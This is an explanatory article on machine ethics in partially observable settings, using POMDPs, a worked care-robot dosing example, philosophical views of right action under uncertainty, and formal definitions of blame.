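# Partially observable settings in machine ethics

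## Hidden moral facts and the POMDP model

Machine ethics is the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. Part of the field concerns partially observable settings, in which a robot, vehicle or program must act without seeing some fact that affects whether the action is right. Researchers often model these settings as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent chooses actions based on the probabilities of what it cannot see.

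For example, on 23 January 2026 a driverless car operated by Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child, who was by then in view, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating more broadly whether the car was appropriately cautious given the school, the hour and the children around, as it explains in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The incident raises the question of how fast a car may pass an SUV when a child might be standing behind it.

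A patient in Madrid went into anaphylactic shock after accidentally receiving amoxicillin. Nobody had entered the patient's allergy to it in the electronic record, so no alert fired. Bakor and Ramírez (2026), in *Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation*, describe the case and compare hospital with primary-care records for 223 patients with a drug allergy on file somewhere. For 36 patients, only the primary-care system listed the allergy. For another 5, it appeared only in free-text notes, which may not trigger alerts. The hospital's allergy list was therefore blank for 41 of the 223 patients (18%), so a blank list was some evidence that a patient had no allergy but far from proof.

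A refusal can be just as hard to see. People with moderate or advanced dementia often decline help with washing, dressing or eating. *How Can We Improve Personal Care Interactions to Reduce Care Refusals* (Backhouse, Killett and colleagues, 2025) lists moving away, clamping the jaw and stiffening the body among the ways they do this. In one scene from the observation study *Nurturing Attentiveness*, a person said "be quickly then" to having their teeth cleaned, but also twice let go of the toothbrush and twice said "I don't want to". Caregivers in such scenes had trouble interpreting the situation and sometimes continued without a clear signal to do so.

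Most systems in machine ethics would have taken the child, the allergy or the refusal as an input. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) observe in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that logic-based methods have dominated the field. A logical rule typically applies once its conditions are known to hold. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) point out in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* that MedEthEx, an early program that advised on medical dilemmas, needed a well-formed dilemma and a list of duties before it could start. Testing also encouraged builders to treat the facts as given. Nallur (2020) found in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* that many builders judged their systems by whether they resolved a standard dilemma in a particular way, and the facts of such dilemmas are usually stipulated.

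Moral principles also make the assumption seem natural. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) formulates a robot's principles in terms of states of the world. These principles determine what the robot ought to do "irrespectively of the agent's information", even though the hospital robot in the paper's example cannot see how urgent its patients' requests are. The planner's judgement function in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns whatever is morally relevant in that step.

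Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, has tools for handling hidden states, but few people in machine ethics had used them by the start of 2024. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) examined 48 papers closely and sorted them by framework, placing two under POMDPs. The count is rough, since papers placed under other frameworks may still involve hidden information.

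### From the MDP to the POMDP

The simpler model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes step-by-step choice by an agent that always knows the current state. In the definition that Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, use, it has four parts:

- a set $S$ of states the world can be in;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- transitions $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
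- a reward $R(s,a)$, a number for how good it is to take action $a$ in state $s$.

An MDP usually also has a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so that later rewards count for less (or for just as much, if $\gamma = 1$). "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. The agent in an MDP always knows its current state, though it may be uncertain about what an action will do.

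The MDP assumes that the agent always knows the current state, which is a strong assumption for a machine that deals with people. Abel and colleagues call full awareness of the state impossible in the real world, especially when the state includes people's desires and beliefs. The POMDP drops this assumption and adds to the MDP a set $\Omega$ of observations; an observation model $O(o \mid s',a)$, the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$; and a starting belief $b_0$, which assigns a probability to each state before the agent acts.

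The reward in a POMDP still depends on the true state, so the model can represent the fact that a second dose harms a patient whatever the robot thought. Moral judgements about states of the world, of the sort Baum and colleagues have in mind, therefore carry over, but the agent can no longer use a policy that looks up the true state and acts on it.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) built a small POMDP for a situation close to the Santa Monica one, in which a car approaches a crosswalk and a large stopped vehicle blocks the view. The state consists of the car's speed, its position and whether a pedestrian is crossing, and only the last of these is uncertain. The actions scale the car's speed from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The car observes how much of the road is hidden from its laser sensor and whether a detector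 reports a pedestrian. The reward is +100 for reaching the end of the path, −50 for failing to yield, and −5 for going faster than 6 metres a second with no pedestrian in view.

Thornton compared the POMDP controller in simulation with a simpler one that slowed down in proportion to the unseen area. With a pedestrian behind the stopped vehicle, the simpler controller slowed, sped up again and narrowly missed the person. It measured how much of the scene was hidden but did not represent what might be there. The POMDP controller crept forward at about 2 metres a second and got stuck behind the vehicle, which Thornton calls too conservative. These were preliminary runs on one stretch of road, and Thornton names the observation model as the part most in need of work. The runs do show that representing the hidden pedestrian changes the controller's behaviour, and that a crude observation model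 can make that behaviour worse.

### The dosing robot

In a smaller example with invented figures, a care robot brings a medicine to a resident who may already have taken today's dose. It can give the medicine, withhold it, or check first, for example by reading the dispenser's log.

| Component | Symbol | In the dosing robot |
|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | dose already taken; dose not taken |
| Actions | $A$ | give; withhold; check |
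| Transitions | $T$ | checking leaves the state as it was; giving or withholding ends the episode |
| Reward | $R$ | give: +10 if not taken, -100 if taken; withhold: -2 if not taken, 0 if taken; check: -1 in either state |
| Observations | $\Omega$ | the check reads "taken" or "not taken" |
| Observation model | $O$ | the reading is right 90% of the time in either state |
| Discount | $\gamma$ | 1, so later rewards count in full |
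| Starting belief | $b_0$ | 0.1 that the dose was taken, 0.9 that it was not |

This follows the pattern of the "tiger problem" in Kaelbling and colleagues, where an agent faces two doors. Opening one gives a reward of 10, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, gives a penalty of 100. The agent can listen first, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger's location correctly 85% of the time.

Suppose the robot cannot check. Each action's expected score is its reward in each state, weighted by the probability of that state:

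- Give: $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) = 9 - 10 = -1$
- Withhold: $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 0 = -1.8$

Giving scores 0.8 higher than withholding. If $p$ is the probability that the dose was taken, giving scores $10 - 110p$ and withholding scores $-2 + 2p$. Giving therefore scores higher when $p$ is below $12/112$, or about 0.107, and the robot starts just below that, at 0.1.

### Why the policy depends on the belief

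The right action depends on how sure the robot is of the state, so its policy has to take the whole probability distribution over states as input. This distribution is the belief, and $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$. Simpler policies don't use the whole distribution. The crudest maps the latest observation straight to an action and remembers nothing. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot lost in an office building, which under such a policy does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Another policy picks the most likely state and acts as if it were certain. For the dosing robot at $p = 0.2$, "not taken" is still by far the most likely state, so a robot following this policy would give the medicine, for an expected score of -12, while withholding it would score -1.6.

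The agent revises its belief after every action and observation by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid b,a)}$$

In words: for each state $s'$, work out how probable it was that the action would lead there, given the old belief. Multiply by how probable the observation is in that state. Then divide by the total of these products over all states, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, write that total out in full:

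$$\Pr(o \mid b,a) = \sum_{s'} O(o \mid s',a) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

It is the probability, before looking, of seeing $o$ at all.

Suppose the dosing robot checks and the reading is "taken". The products for "taken" and "not taken" are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, so the new belief that the dose was taken is 0.5. It is this low despite the check's 90% accuracy because the dose was unlikely to have been taken, which makes false "taken" readings as common as true ones. If the reading is "not taken", the products are 0.01 and 0.81, and the probability that the dose was taken falls to about 0.012. A check may be worthwhile because the two readings lead to beliefs on opposite sides of the 0.107 threshold.

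Why is the belief enough? A robot could store its whole history of actions and observations instead, but Kaelbling and colleagues explain that it would gain nothing by it. The belief is a sufficient statistic: once the agent has computed it properly, nothing further about the past tells it more about the present state. Take a robot that checks twice and reads first "taken", then "not taken". Its belief goes from 0.1 to 0.5 and back to 0.1. With the readings in the other order it also ends at 0.1, the same as a robot that never checked. All three face the same choice from there on and should make it the same way. (Two of them have paid for checks, but no later action gets that back.)

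This holds only if the model is right. The rule assumes that each reading depends only on the current state and action, so two checks err independently. If the robot reads the same faulty log twice, the second reading adds nothing, and a robot that counts it as fresh evidence becomes overconfident. Making the log's reliability part of the state fixes this. The observation model also needs numerical estimates. The Madrid records suggest that a hospital allergy list is blank for roughly 18% of patients with an allergy on file, but that sample excludes patients whose allergy nobody ever recorded, so the true rate of missed allergies may well be higher.

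Treating beliefs as states turns the POMDP back into an MDP. The expected reward of an action at a belief is $r(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$, the same sum that gave -1 and -1.8 earlier. This MDP can be solved exactly only in small cases. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the agent also seems to be rewarded merely for believing that things are good. They answer that a belief built from a correct model gives the true probabilities, so the expected reward is also the true one. With an incorrect model, the problem is real. A dosing robot that starts from a probability of 0.01 when the true figure is 0.1 will expect 8.9 from giving the medicine but get -1 on average.

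### Facts, wishes and standards

Mathematically, a POMDP state can contain anything, and people have used it to represent quite different things. For moral purposes, it helps to distinguish three kinds.

The child behind the SUV, the allergy and the earlier dose are facts about the world that someone could in principle have checked. They often become known later, which lets engineers measure how reliable the evidence was.

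Evidence about what a person wants comes largely from that person, who may have reasons to shape it. In Baum and colleagues' hospital example, a patient might be requesting water or resuscitation. The designers deliberately withhold the request's priority from the robot, since patients who could state it might always claim the highest, so the robot has to work from the probabilities of the various tasks. The robot's actions can also change what a person wants, whereas reading a dispenser's log does not change whether a resident took a pill. Backhouse and colleagues list a caregiver acting too quickly or not listening among the causes of refusal, so a model of a resident's wishes needs transitions in which the robot's own approach makes a willing person unwilling.

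Last, it may be unclear which values or principles are right, a problem known as moral uncertainty. Abel and colleagues bring it into the POMDP by making the "true" ethical utility function part of the hidden state. The observation model is then hard to specify. Nallur notes that an agent of this kind learns from what it can observe, so the designer has to make sure that ethical behaviour can be derived from those observations. It is fairly clear what a dispenser log would record if the resident had taken the pill, but much less clear what any sensor would record if an overdose were morally worse than the designer had supposed.

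All three can arise with a single resident. Checking the log can help show whether the resident has had the dose, and asking the resident can help show whether they want it. Neither helps determine whether -100 is the right number for a double dose. If the number is changed to -110, giving the medicine scores -2 and withholding it scores -1.8, so the robot should now withhold it, although nothing about the resident has changed.

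## Choosing a standard of right action and blame when facts are hidden

The rewards in the dosing robot's model specify how good or bad each outcome is, but not what counts as acting rightly. Suppose the robot gives the medicine and the resident turns out to have taken it already. The robot acted wrongly if we judge it by the facts, but it may have acted rightly if we judge it by what its evidence supported or by what it actually believed. The robot's designers and anyone investigating the double dose have to choose among these standards first.

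*Living with Uncertainty* (Zimmerman, 2008) defines three views of what an agent ought to do. On the Objective View, the agent ought to perform the available act that is in fact the best. On the Subjective View, it ought to perform the act it believes to be the best. On the Prospective View, what it ought to do depends on the evidence available to it. Zimmerman first identifies the right act as the one that is "probably the best" and later, roughly, as the one with the greatest expected value given that evidence. In one of his cases, a doctor, Jill, must choose between drugs A, B and C for a patient. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and her evidence indicates that C would be. She therefore ought to give A on the Objective View, B on the Subjective View and C on the Prospective View.

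### Choosing an act that cannot be the best

Much of the debate concerns a related case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991 and that Mason (2017) quotes in *Do the Right Thing*. Jill's patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of two other drugs will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, assigns illustrative utilities to a version of the case: +100 for a complete cure, -100 for death, +75 for the safe drug and -50 for prescribing nothing. If each risky drug is equally likely to be the cure, prescribing either has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-100) = 0$, against 75 for the safe drug. A risky drug would have a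 higher expected utility than the safe one only if Jill were more than 87.5% sure it was the cure.

So Jill should prescribe the safe drug, even though she knows it is not the best one. It would be a mistake to aim at the act most likely to be objectively right, because that would lead her to prescribe one of the risky drugs, each of which has an even chance of being the right choice.

The miners case has the same structure. *The Case of the Miners* (Andrić, 2013) discusses a version in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and rising water threatens both shafts. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the one with the miners in it, all ten live, and if they block the empty one, all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and the lowest miner drowns. With even odds on where the miners are, blocking one shaft saves five miners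 on average, while blocking neither saves nine.

Andrić argues that this verdict still holds in hindsight. If the rescuers block shaft A on a guess and all ten miners survive, it is still natural to think that the rescuers took an irresponsible risk and should not have done it. But when Oedipus learns that the man he killed was his father, he concludes that he acted wrongly, whatever his evidence was at the time. Andrić does not try to explain why the two cases differ, so his argument supports judging by the evidence in cases like the miners', but not in every case.

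The miners case is also a problem for the rule-based systems that have dominated machine ethics. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, a program that reasons by cases will conclude that the rescuers ought to block a shaft, but they should block neither. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane responded by giving up modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer Q from P and "if P then Q". Andrić has a less drastic solution. He reads the two conditionals as describing the best thing to happen, rather than what the rescuers ought to do. In a POMDP, such statements belong in the reward, which depends on the true state, and do not by themselves determine the policy.

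The dosing robot is in a similar position once it can check. Suppose "checking first" means reading the log once, then giving the medicine if the reading is "not taken" and withholding it if it is "taken". If the resident has not had the dose, checking first scores an average of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 7.8$. If the resident has had the dose, the average is $-1 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -11$.

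| Action | Score if dose not taken | Score if dose taken | Expected score when the probability of "taken" is 0.1 | Expected score when it is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give at once | 10 | -100 | -1 | 8.9 |
| Withhold at once | -2 | 0 | -1.8 | -1.98 |
| Check first | 7.8 | -11 | 5.92 | 7.61 |

If the robot knew the true state, the best act would be either to give the medicine at once or to withhold it at once, never to check first. But at the starting belief of 0.1, checking first scores 5.92, while both alternatives score below zero.

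The last column describes a robot that starts with a probability of 0.01 that its resident has had the dose, although its evidence supports 0.1. If the resident has in fact had the dose, all three standards diverge, as they do in Zimmerman's case. The robot should withhold the medicine according to the facts, check first according to its evidence, and give the medicine at once according to its own belief.

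Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that an agent cannot always safely act on an objective ought, even when it knows one. Their rescuers don't know which shaft they objectively ought to block, but they know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, since blocking the right one entails blocking one. They still should not block a shaft. The argument assumes that if one ought to do something, one also ought to do whatever it entails. Philosophers dispute that principle in general, though Muñoz and Spencer make a good case that it holds here. The dosing robot can likewise infer that it objectively ought to act without checking, because that is true in both states. If it were instructed to do whatever it knows to be objectively required, it would skip the check.

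### The objectivist's reply

Objectivists can agree that Jill would be reckless to gamble and still deny that this settles what she ought to do. Graham gives a qualified defence of their view in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In his main example, Chen can flip a light switch to help someone find a wallet. The switch is connected to a bomb that will kill twenty people, but Chen has no evidence of this. For the objectivist, Chen acts wrongly but blamelessly if she flips the switch, like a person who takes someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. Graham adds that, given what she believes, Chen would even be blameworthy for *not* flipping it. An objectivist who separates wrongness from blame this sharply can answer many counterexamples.

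Jill's case is harder for objectivists to accommodate, as Littlejohn explains in a review of Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty*, because Jill knows her own choice is not the best one, whereas Chen believes hers is. Zimmerman holds that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be overall wrong. He also thinks everyone, including objectivists, would choose the safe drug in Jill's place. If he is right on both points, objectivists do not really believe that choosing it is wrong.

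Littlejohn suggests that objectivists could treat Jill's obligation as conditional: given that she cannot tell the drugs apart, she ought to give the safe one. He compares this to an adviser who thinks a student should go to law school but, knowing the student won't, recommends a good philosophy programme. He admits that objectivists would still need to explain how such obligations work. An objectivist could also rank wrong acts by seriousness and let Jill accept a small, certain wrong to avoid a possible killing. Both proposals seem workable, but they work by reintroducing Jill's evidence. A dosing robot built on either would check the log first, just as it would under the evidence-based standard.

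*Subjective Rightness* (Smith, 2010) gives a reason to doubt that the objectivist can keep the same standard and simply excuse people like Jill. After a plane hits a skyscraper, a security guard called Pete must send office workers down by the stairs or by the lifts. He believes that the lifts have an 80% chance of failing and that the stairs have a 50% chance of being too slow. He chooses the stairs and the workers die, although the lifts would have worked. Pete is not to blame, but he cannot give the usual excuse that he thought he was doing the objectively right thing, because he only thought that the stairs were the better bet. The Objective View has no standard for ranking bets, so it cannot explain what was good about his choice.

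The objective standard still has a role in giving advice. Littlejohn imagines an adviser who knows which drug cures and tells the doctor, "You should give drug A". The adviser seems to be saying something true and disagreeing with a doctor who favours the safe drug. Similarly, a nurse who saw the resident take the pill should tell the robot to withhold the medicine, however good the robot's reasons for giving it.

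### Problems for the evidence-based standard

Zimmerman thinks only one "ought" can count. If Jill asks which drug to give and hears that objectively she ought to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C, she still doesn't know which to give. Mason, a pluralist, thinks all the senses of "ought" can be useful. A designer can follow Mason when evaluating acts, scoring the same act by the facts for one purpose and by the evidence for another. But the robot can only do one thing at a time, so its policy needs a single "ought", as Zimmerman argues.

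Littlejohn tests the evidence-based answer with a case built to mirror Jackson's. A patient will be very ill for a few days if the doctor does nothing (-100) and much better on drug B (+40). The doctor's old statistics professor brings drugs A and C, one of which cures quickly (+80) while the other kills slowly (-200). The professor will say which is which if the doctor solves a probability problem, but if the doctor gets it wrong, he will flip a mental coin to decide whether to tell the truth. The doctor must find the chance that a defective widget came from Betaville, given that 40% of widgets come from Alphatown, where 3% are defective, and 60% come from Betaville, where 6% are. The doctor answers 75%, and the professor names drug A as the cure.

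The answer is right, since $0.036 / (0.036 + 0.012) = 0.75$. The doctor's evidence therefore establishes that drug A is the cure, and on the Prospective View the doctor apparently ought to give it. But a doctor who is bad at arithmetic would be reckless to do so. If $c$ is the doctor's confidence in the answer, drug A has an expected score of $-60 + 140c$, which is higher than drug B's 40 only when $c$ is above about 0.71. A less confident doctor should give drug B, even though the doctor knows that a better mathematician with the same evidence would choose one of the other two drugs. This closely resembles Zimmerman's argument against objectivists.

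Zimmerman could reply that the doctor's evidence includes evidence about the doctor's own arithmetic. Littlejohn worries that this reply makes duties depend on how confident people happen to be, and so would require overconfident doctors to take risks they shouldn't. The problem matters for machines too, since many robots will have to act on approximate calculations. Unlike Littlejohn's doctor, a robot's designer can count the robot's errors in tests, and the robot can then allow for its measured error rate instead of relying on its own confidence. This helps only to the extent that the tests resemble the situations the robot later faces.

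Feldman raises a more basic objection. Utilitarians turned to expected utility because nobody can foresee all the actual results of an act, but calculating expected utility takes even more information: every alternative, every possible outcome of each, and a value and a probability for every outcome. Feldman found that at least 24,000 prescription drugs were available in the United States, which gives a real doctor in Jill's position millions of options once doses and combinations are counted. A POMDP avoids this problem because its designer has specified all of this in advance. The dosing robot has only two states, three actions and a short table of rewards, so it can calculate expected utility. If the designer has left something out, such as an allergy, the robot's calculations will not show the omission.

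### Actual and reasonable beliefs

A designer who accepts that right action depends on probabilities must still decide whether these are the probabilities the robot has or the ones it should have had. Smith addresses this question for people in *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs*. She uses "reasonable beliefs" to mean the beliefs an agent would have had after investigating as the agent ought to have done.

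Cases of carelessness seem to favour a standard based on reasonable beliefs. In one of Smith's examples, Brad, a physician's assistant, has to treat a migraine with one of two standard drugs. One must be injected into a muscle and the other into a vein, and the labels say so clearly. Brad confuses the two, injects the wrong one without looking at the label, and the patient loses an arm. He sincerely believed he was doing it correctly, yet he seems to have acted wrongly. Smith agrees that he did, but points out that Brad's actual beliefs are enough to explain why. Brad knew that a mistake would be serious and that checking the label would take no effort, so by his own beliefs he should have checked. The same is true of a dosing robot that has a belief of 0.1 and gives the medicine at once, since by its own belief checking first scores almost seven points more.

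Smith separates the two views with a case in which the chance to look has passed. A gunman puts two handguns, A and B, in front of Linda and gives her a minute to inspect them. One is loaded and the other is empty. She must then fire one at a student, or he will shoot everyone in the room. Linda is flustered and doesn't inspect them. When the minute is up, all she knows is that guns of A's type are slightly more likely to misfire, so she picks A. It is loaded, and the student dies. If the right act depends on what it would have been reasonable for Linda to believe, she should have picked B, because an inspection would have shown her that it was empty. If it depends on what she actually believed, she was wrong not to inspect the guns but right to choose A afterwards.

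Smith reports that people have conflicting intuitions about Linda and don't give them up, so she argues from the purpose of the standard, which people need to decide what to do when they lack information. Linda cannot follow an instruction to act on what she would have believed, because she doesn't know what that is. Even someone who knows what the instruction requires may be unable to do it. A medic on a space station failed to research antibiotics before launch and so left the most effective one behind. Ground control has since told him which one it was, so he knows what a properly prepared medic would use, but he doesn't have it. Smith holds that, in general, people should make the best of a bad situation, even one they created. For example, someone who foolishly took out a mortgage still ought to pay it.

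This seems right for the dosing robot's policy. Suppose the robot should have read the log an hour ago, the log is now offline and the medicine is due. The robot can't act on a reading that it never took. At a belief of 0.1 it should give the medicine, because -1 is better than -1.8, and its earlier lapse does not change that. (Graham quotes critics of objectivism who say that a moral theory must be usable, and asks "Usable how? And by whom?" For a robot there is a fairly clear answer: the program has to be able to compute its action from the inputs it has.)

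By contrast, the robot that starts from 0.01 does what it subjectively ought to do on Smith's view, because giving at once is better than checking according to its own belief. Whatever went wrong happened earlier, when it acquired that belief. A designer therefore needs both standards, using the robot's actual belief to select its actions and the evidence to judge whether that belief was acceptable.

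### Measuring blame

An investigator who looks only at outcomes will sometimes blame the wrong party. In another of Smith's skyscraper cases, a guard with a grudge sends her ex-husband's colleagues to the lifts. She expects them to be trapped, but sending them there saves their lives. Some computer scientists have tried to define blame so that it depends on what the agent believed beforehand.

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome, which depends on the facts, as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. An act that did not help to cause the outcome has a responsibility of 0. The degree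 of blame is the expected degree of responsibility, using the agent's probabilities before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows who. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

If a dosing robot gives the medicine immediately, its degree of blame for a double dose is 0.1, because there is a 0.1 chance that giving the medicine will cause one. If the robot has first read "not taken", its degree of blame is about 0.012. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's other options, though they accept that a moral judgement must consider them.

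Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, put the alternatives in. For an act $a$, an alternative $a'$ and a bad outcome $\varphi$, they first ask how much more likely the agent's act made the outcome:

$$\delta_{a,a',\varphi} = \max\bigl(0,\ \Pr(\varphi \mid a) - \Pr(\varphi \mid a')\bigr)$$

Here $\Pr(\varphi \mid a)$ stands for the probability of the outcome if the agent performs $a$. They then discount the difference by the extra cost of the alternative:

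$$db_N(a,a',\varphi) = \delta_{a,a',\varphi} \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\,0)}{N}$$

The function $c$ gives the expected cost of an act to the agent, and $N$ is a number larger than any of these costs. The larger $N$ is, the less a given cost reduces the agent's blame. The discount accounts for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Whether Tom died depended entirely on whether Bob acted, but few people would blame Bob for not acting.

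Suppose the dosing robot gives at once when it could have checked first. The probability of a double dose is 0.1 if it gives at once and $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ if it checks first, since the log reads wrongly 10% of the time. Checking costs 1 and giving costs nothing. With $N = 10$, the robot's blameworthiness relative to checking is

$$(0.1 - 0.01) \times \frac{10 - 1}{10} = 0.081$$

With $N = 2$ it would be 0.045, and with a very large $N$ it would approach 0.09. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect $N$ to vary with the situation and do not say how to set it. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest figure that any alternative yields, so withholding, which removes the risk of a double dose, must also be considered. What counts as a cost is partly up to the modeller. If withholding costs nothing, the overall degree rises to 0.1, and if the designer counts the 1.8 points that the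 robot expects to lose by withholding, it is 0.082.

The score is the same whether or not the resident had taken the dose, which fits the view that good luck doesn't make a gamble less blameworthy. But it doesn't measure whether the act was right. A robot that checks first has a 0.09 chance of wrongly withholding a dose that the resident needed, and giving the dose at once would have avoided that at no extra cost. Its blameworthiness for a missed dose is therefore 0.09, slightly more than the careless robot's 0.081 for a double dose. The formula ignores how bad each outcome is, so an investigator can't compare these figures without weighing the harms separately. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that, under the formula, someone who diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, is fully blameworthy for the one death.

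### Who answers for the belief

If the robot is wrongly certain that the resident has not had the dose, it assigns zero probability to a double dose whether or not it checks. The difference between the two probabilities is zero, so its blameworthiness is also zero, even if the resident dies. A smaller error lowers blameworthiness by less. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.01 to the resident having had the dose has a blameworthiness of 0.0081, a tenth of what it would be with the correct belief.

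Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss two human versions of this problem. A driver who has had several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely, and a doctor may honestly think a drug safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. In both cases they would replace the person's actual probabilities with the ones the person ought to have had. Putting 0.1 back into the robot's calculation restores the score of 0.081. This is compatible with Smith's argument because the substitution is used to assign blame afterwards, and nobody has to act on it.

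The substitution fits the doctor better than the robot, because the doctor could have read the warnings. A robot that starts from a probability of exactly zero will stay there whatever it observes, since Bayes' rule multiplies by the old probability. It also believes that checking would waste a point. If anyone failed to find something out, it was probably the person who set the probability to zero.

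Philosophers call this sort of failure culpable ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks a woman's arm. On the usual view, John's ignorance excuses him unless he is to blame for it. He might be to blame if he had thrown away the operating booklet or ignored a sign above the button. Smith calls such an earlier act or omission a "benighting act". A designer commits a benighting act by setting the robot's starting belief without finding out how often residents take their own medicine.

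It is less certain that the designer is blameworthy for it. If blame requires awareness, John is blameworthy only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. If he did not know, his blame would have to rest on a still earlier act that made him ignorant of that, and so on. Zimmerman accepts the consequence that people are rarely culpable for their ignorance. Others reply that being able to become aware is enough. On Zimmerman's view, a careless designer who never thought about the starting belief might escape blame entirely. A written requirement to justify each starting probability would make that less likely, because a designer who ignored it would usually know they were doing so.

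Several parties may also share the blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) first calculates how blameworthy a group is from what its members could have achieved by coordinating and at what cost. It then divides the total using the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each member adds over every order in which the group could form. Suppose that any group able to prevent the robot's careless dose has a blameworthiness of 0.081. If only the designer could have prevented it, by entering a better starting belief, the designer bears all 0.081. If the robot could also have prevented it alone, say because a separate routine could have triggered a check, each bears about 0.04. The division therefore depends on whether a programmed robot could have acted differently, which has to be assumed before the calculation begins. The method also allows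 each agent only one action, whereas a designer may set a belief months before the robot first acts on it, and the robot may then act on it every day.

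## Deciding what goes into the hidden state

The designer of a dosing robot has to choose the hidden variables before setting the robot's starting belief about them. So far the robot has had one, whether the resident has taken today's dose. The designer of a real care robot could also include others, such as whether the resident's kidneys can cope with a double dose. The robot can learn only about variables the designer has put into the state, and each one needs transitions, an observation model and a starting probability.

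*Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (Upreti, Ciupa and Belle, 2025) separates "circumstantial dicta", such as road conditions or a patient's history, from "ethical prescripts", objectives such as protecting pedestrians. It combines the two in a joint distribution, $P(C,E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C)$, so that the weight on an objective can depend on the circumstances. In a POMDP, it helps to divide the circumstances further into ordinary facts $x$ and morally relevant facts $m$. The state becomes $s = (x, m, v)$, where $v$ is the standard of value. A fact is morally relevant if changing it alone would change how good or bad some action is. Ordinary facts matter only through the transitions and observations.

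| Part of the state | Example for the dosing robot | Does it change? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | Whether the log is faulty | When it breaks or someone repairs it | Comparing the log with a pill count |
| Morally relevant fact | Whether the resident has had the dose | When someone takes or gives a dose | The log |
| Morally relevant fact | Whether the resident's kidneys are weak | Slowly | Medical records and blood tests |
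| Morally relevant fact | Whether the resident wants the medicine | Often, partly because of what the robot does | What the resident says and does |
| Standard of value | How bad a double dose is compared with a missed one | Fixed, in most models | Disputed |

Which facts are morally relevant depends on the standard. If the reward gives no weight to refusals, whether the resident wants the medicine has no moral relevance and is useful only for predicting whether they will swallow it.

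Upreti and colleagues require the probabilities of the circumstances to add up to 1, as if only one could hold at a time. But two of their examples, a patient in critical condition and a patient with a history of heart disease, can describe the same patient. A POMDP avoids this by having a separate state for each combination of circumstances, but every yes-or-no variable then doubles the number of states.

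### Leaving out a moral variable

Suppose that one resident in ten has weak kidneys. A double dose scores -910 for them and only -10 for everyone else. The average is -100, the figure already in the robot's model, so the model is right on average. If the robot can read the log once at most and starts from a belief of 0.1, the expected scores are:

| Action | Weak kidneys | Healthy kidneys | Average over residents |
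|---|---|---|---|
| Give at once | -82 | 8 | -1 |
| Withhold at once | -1.8 | -1.8 | -1.8 |
| Check first | -2.18 | 6.82 | 5.92 |

A robot without a variable for kidney function will check first with every resident, although this is not the best policy for any of them. The best policy is to withhold the medicine from residents with weak kidneys and give it to the others at once.

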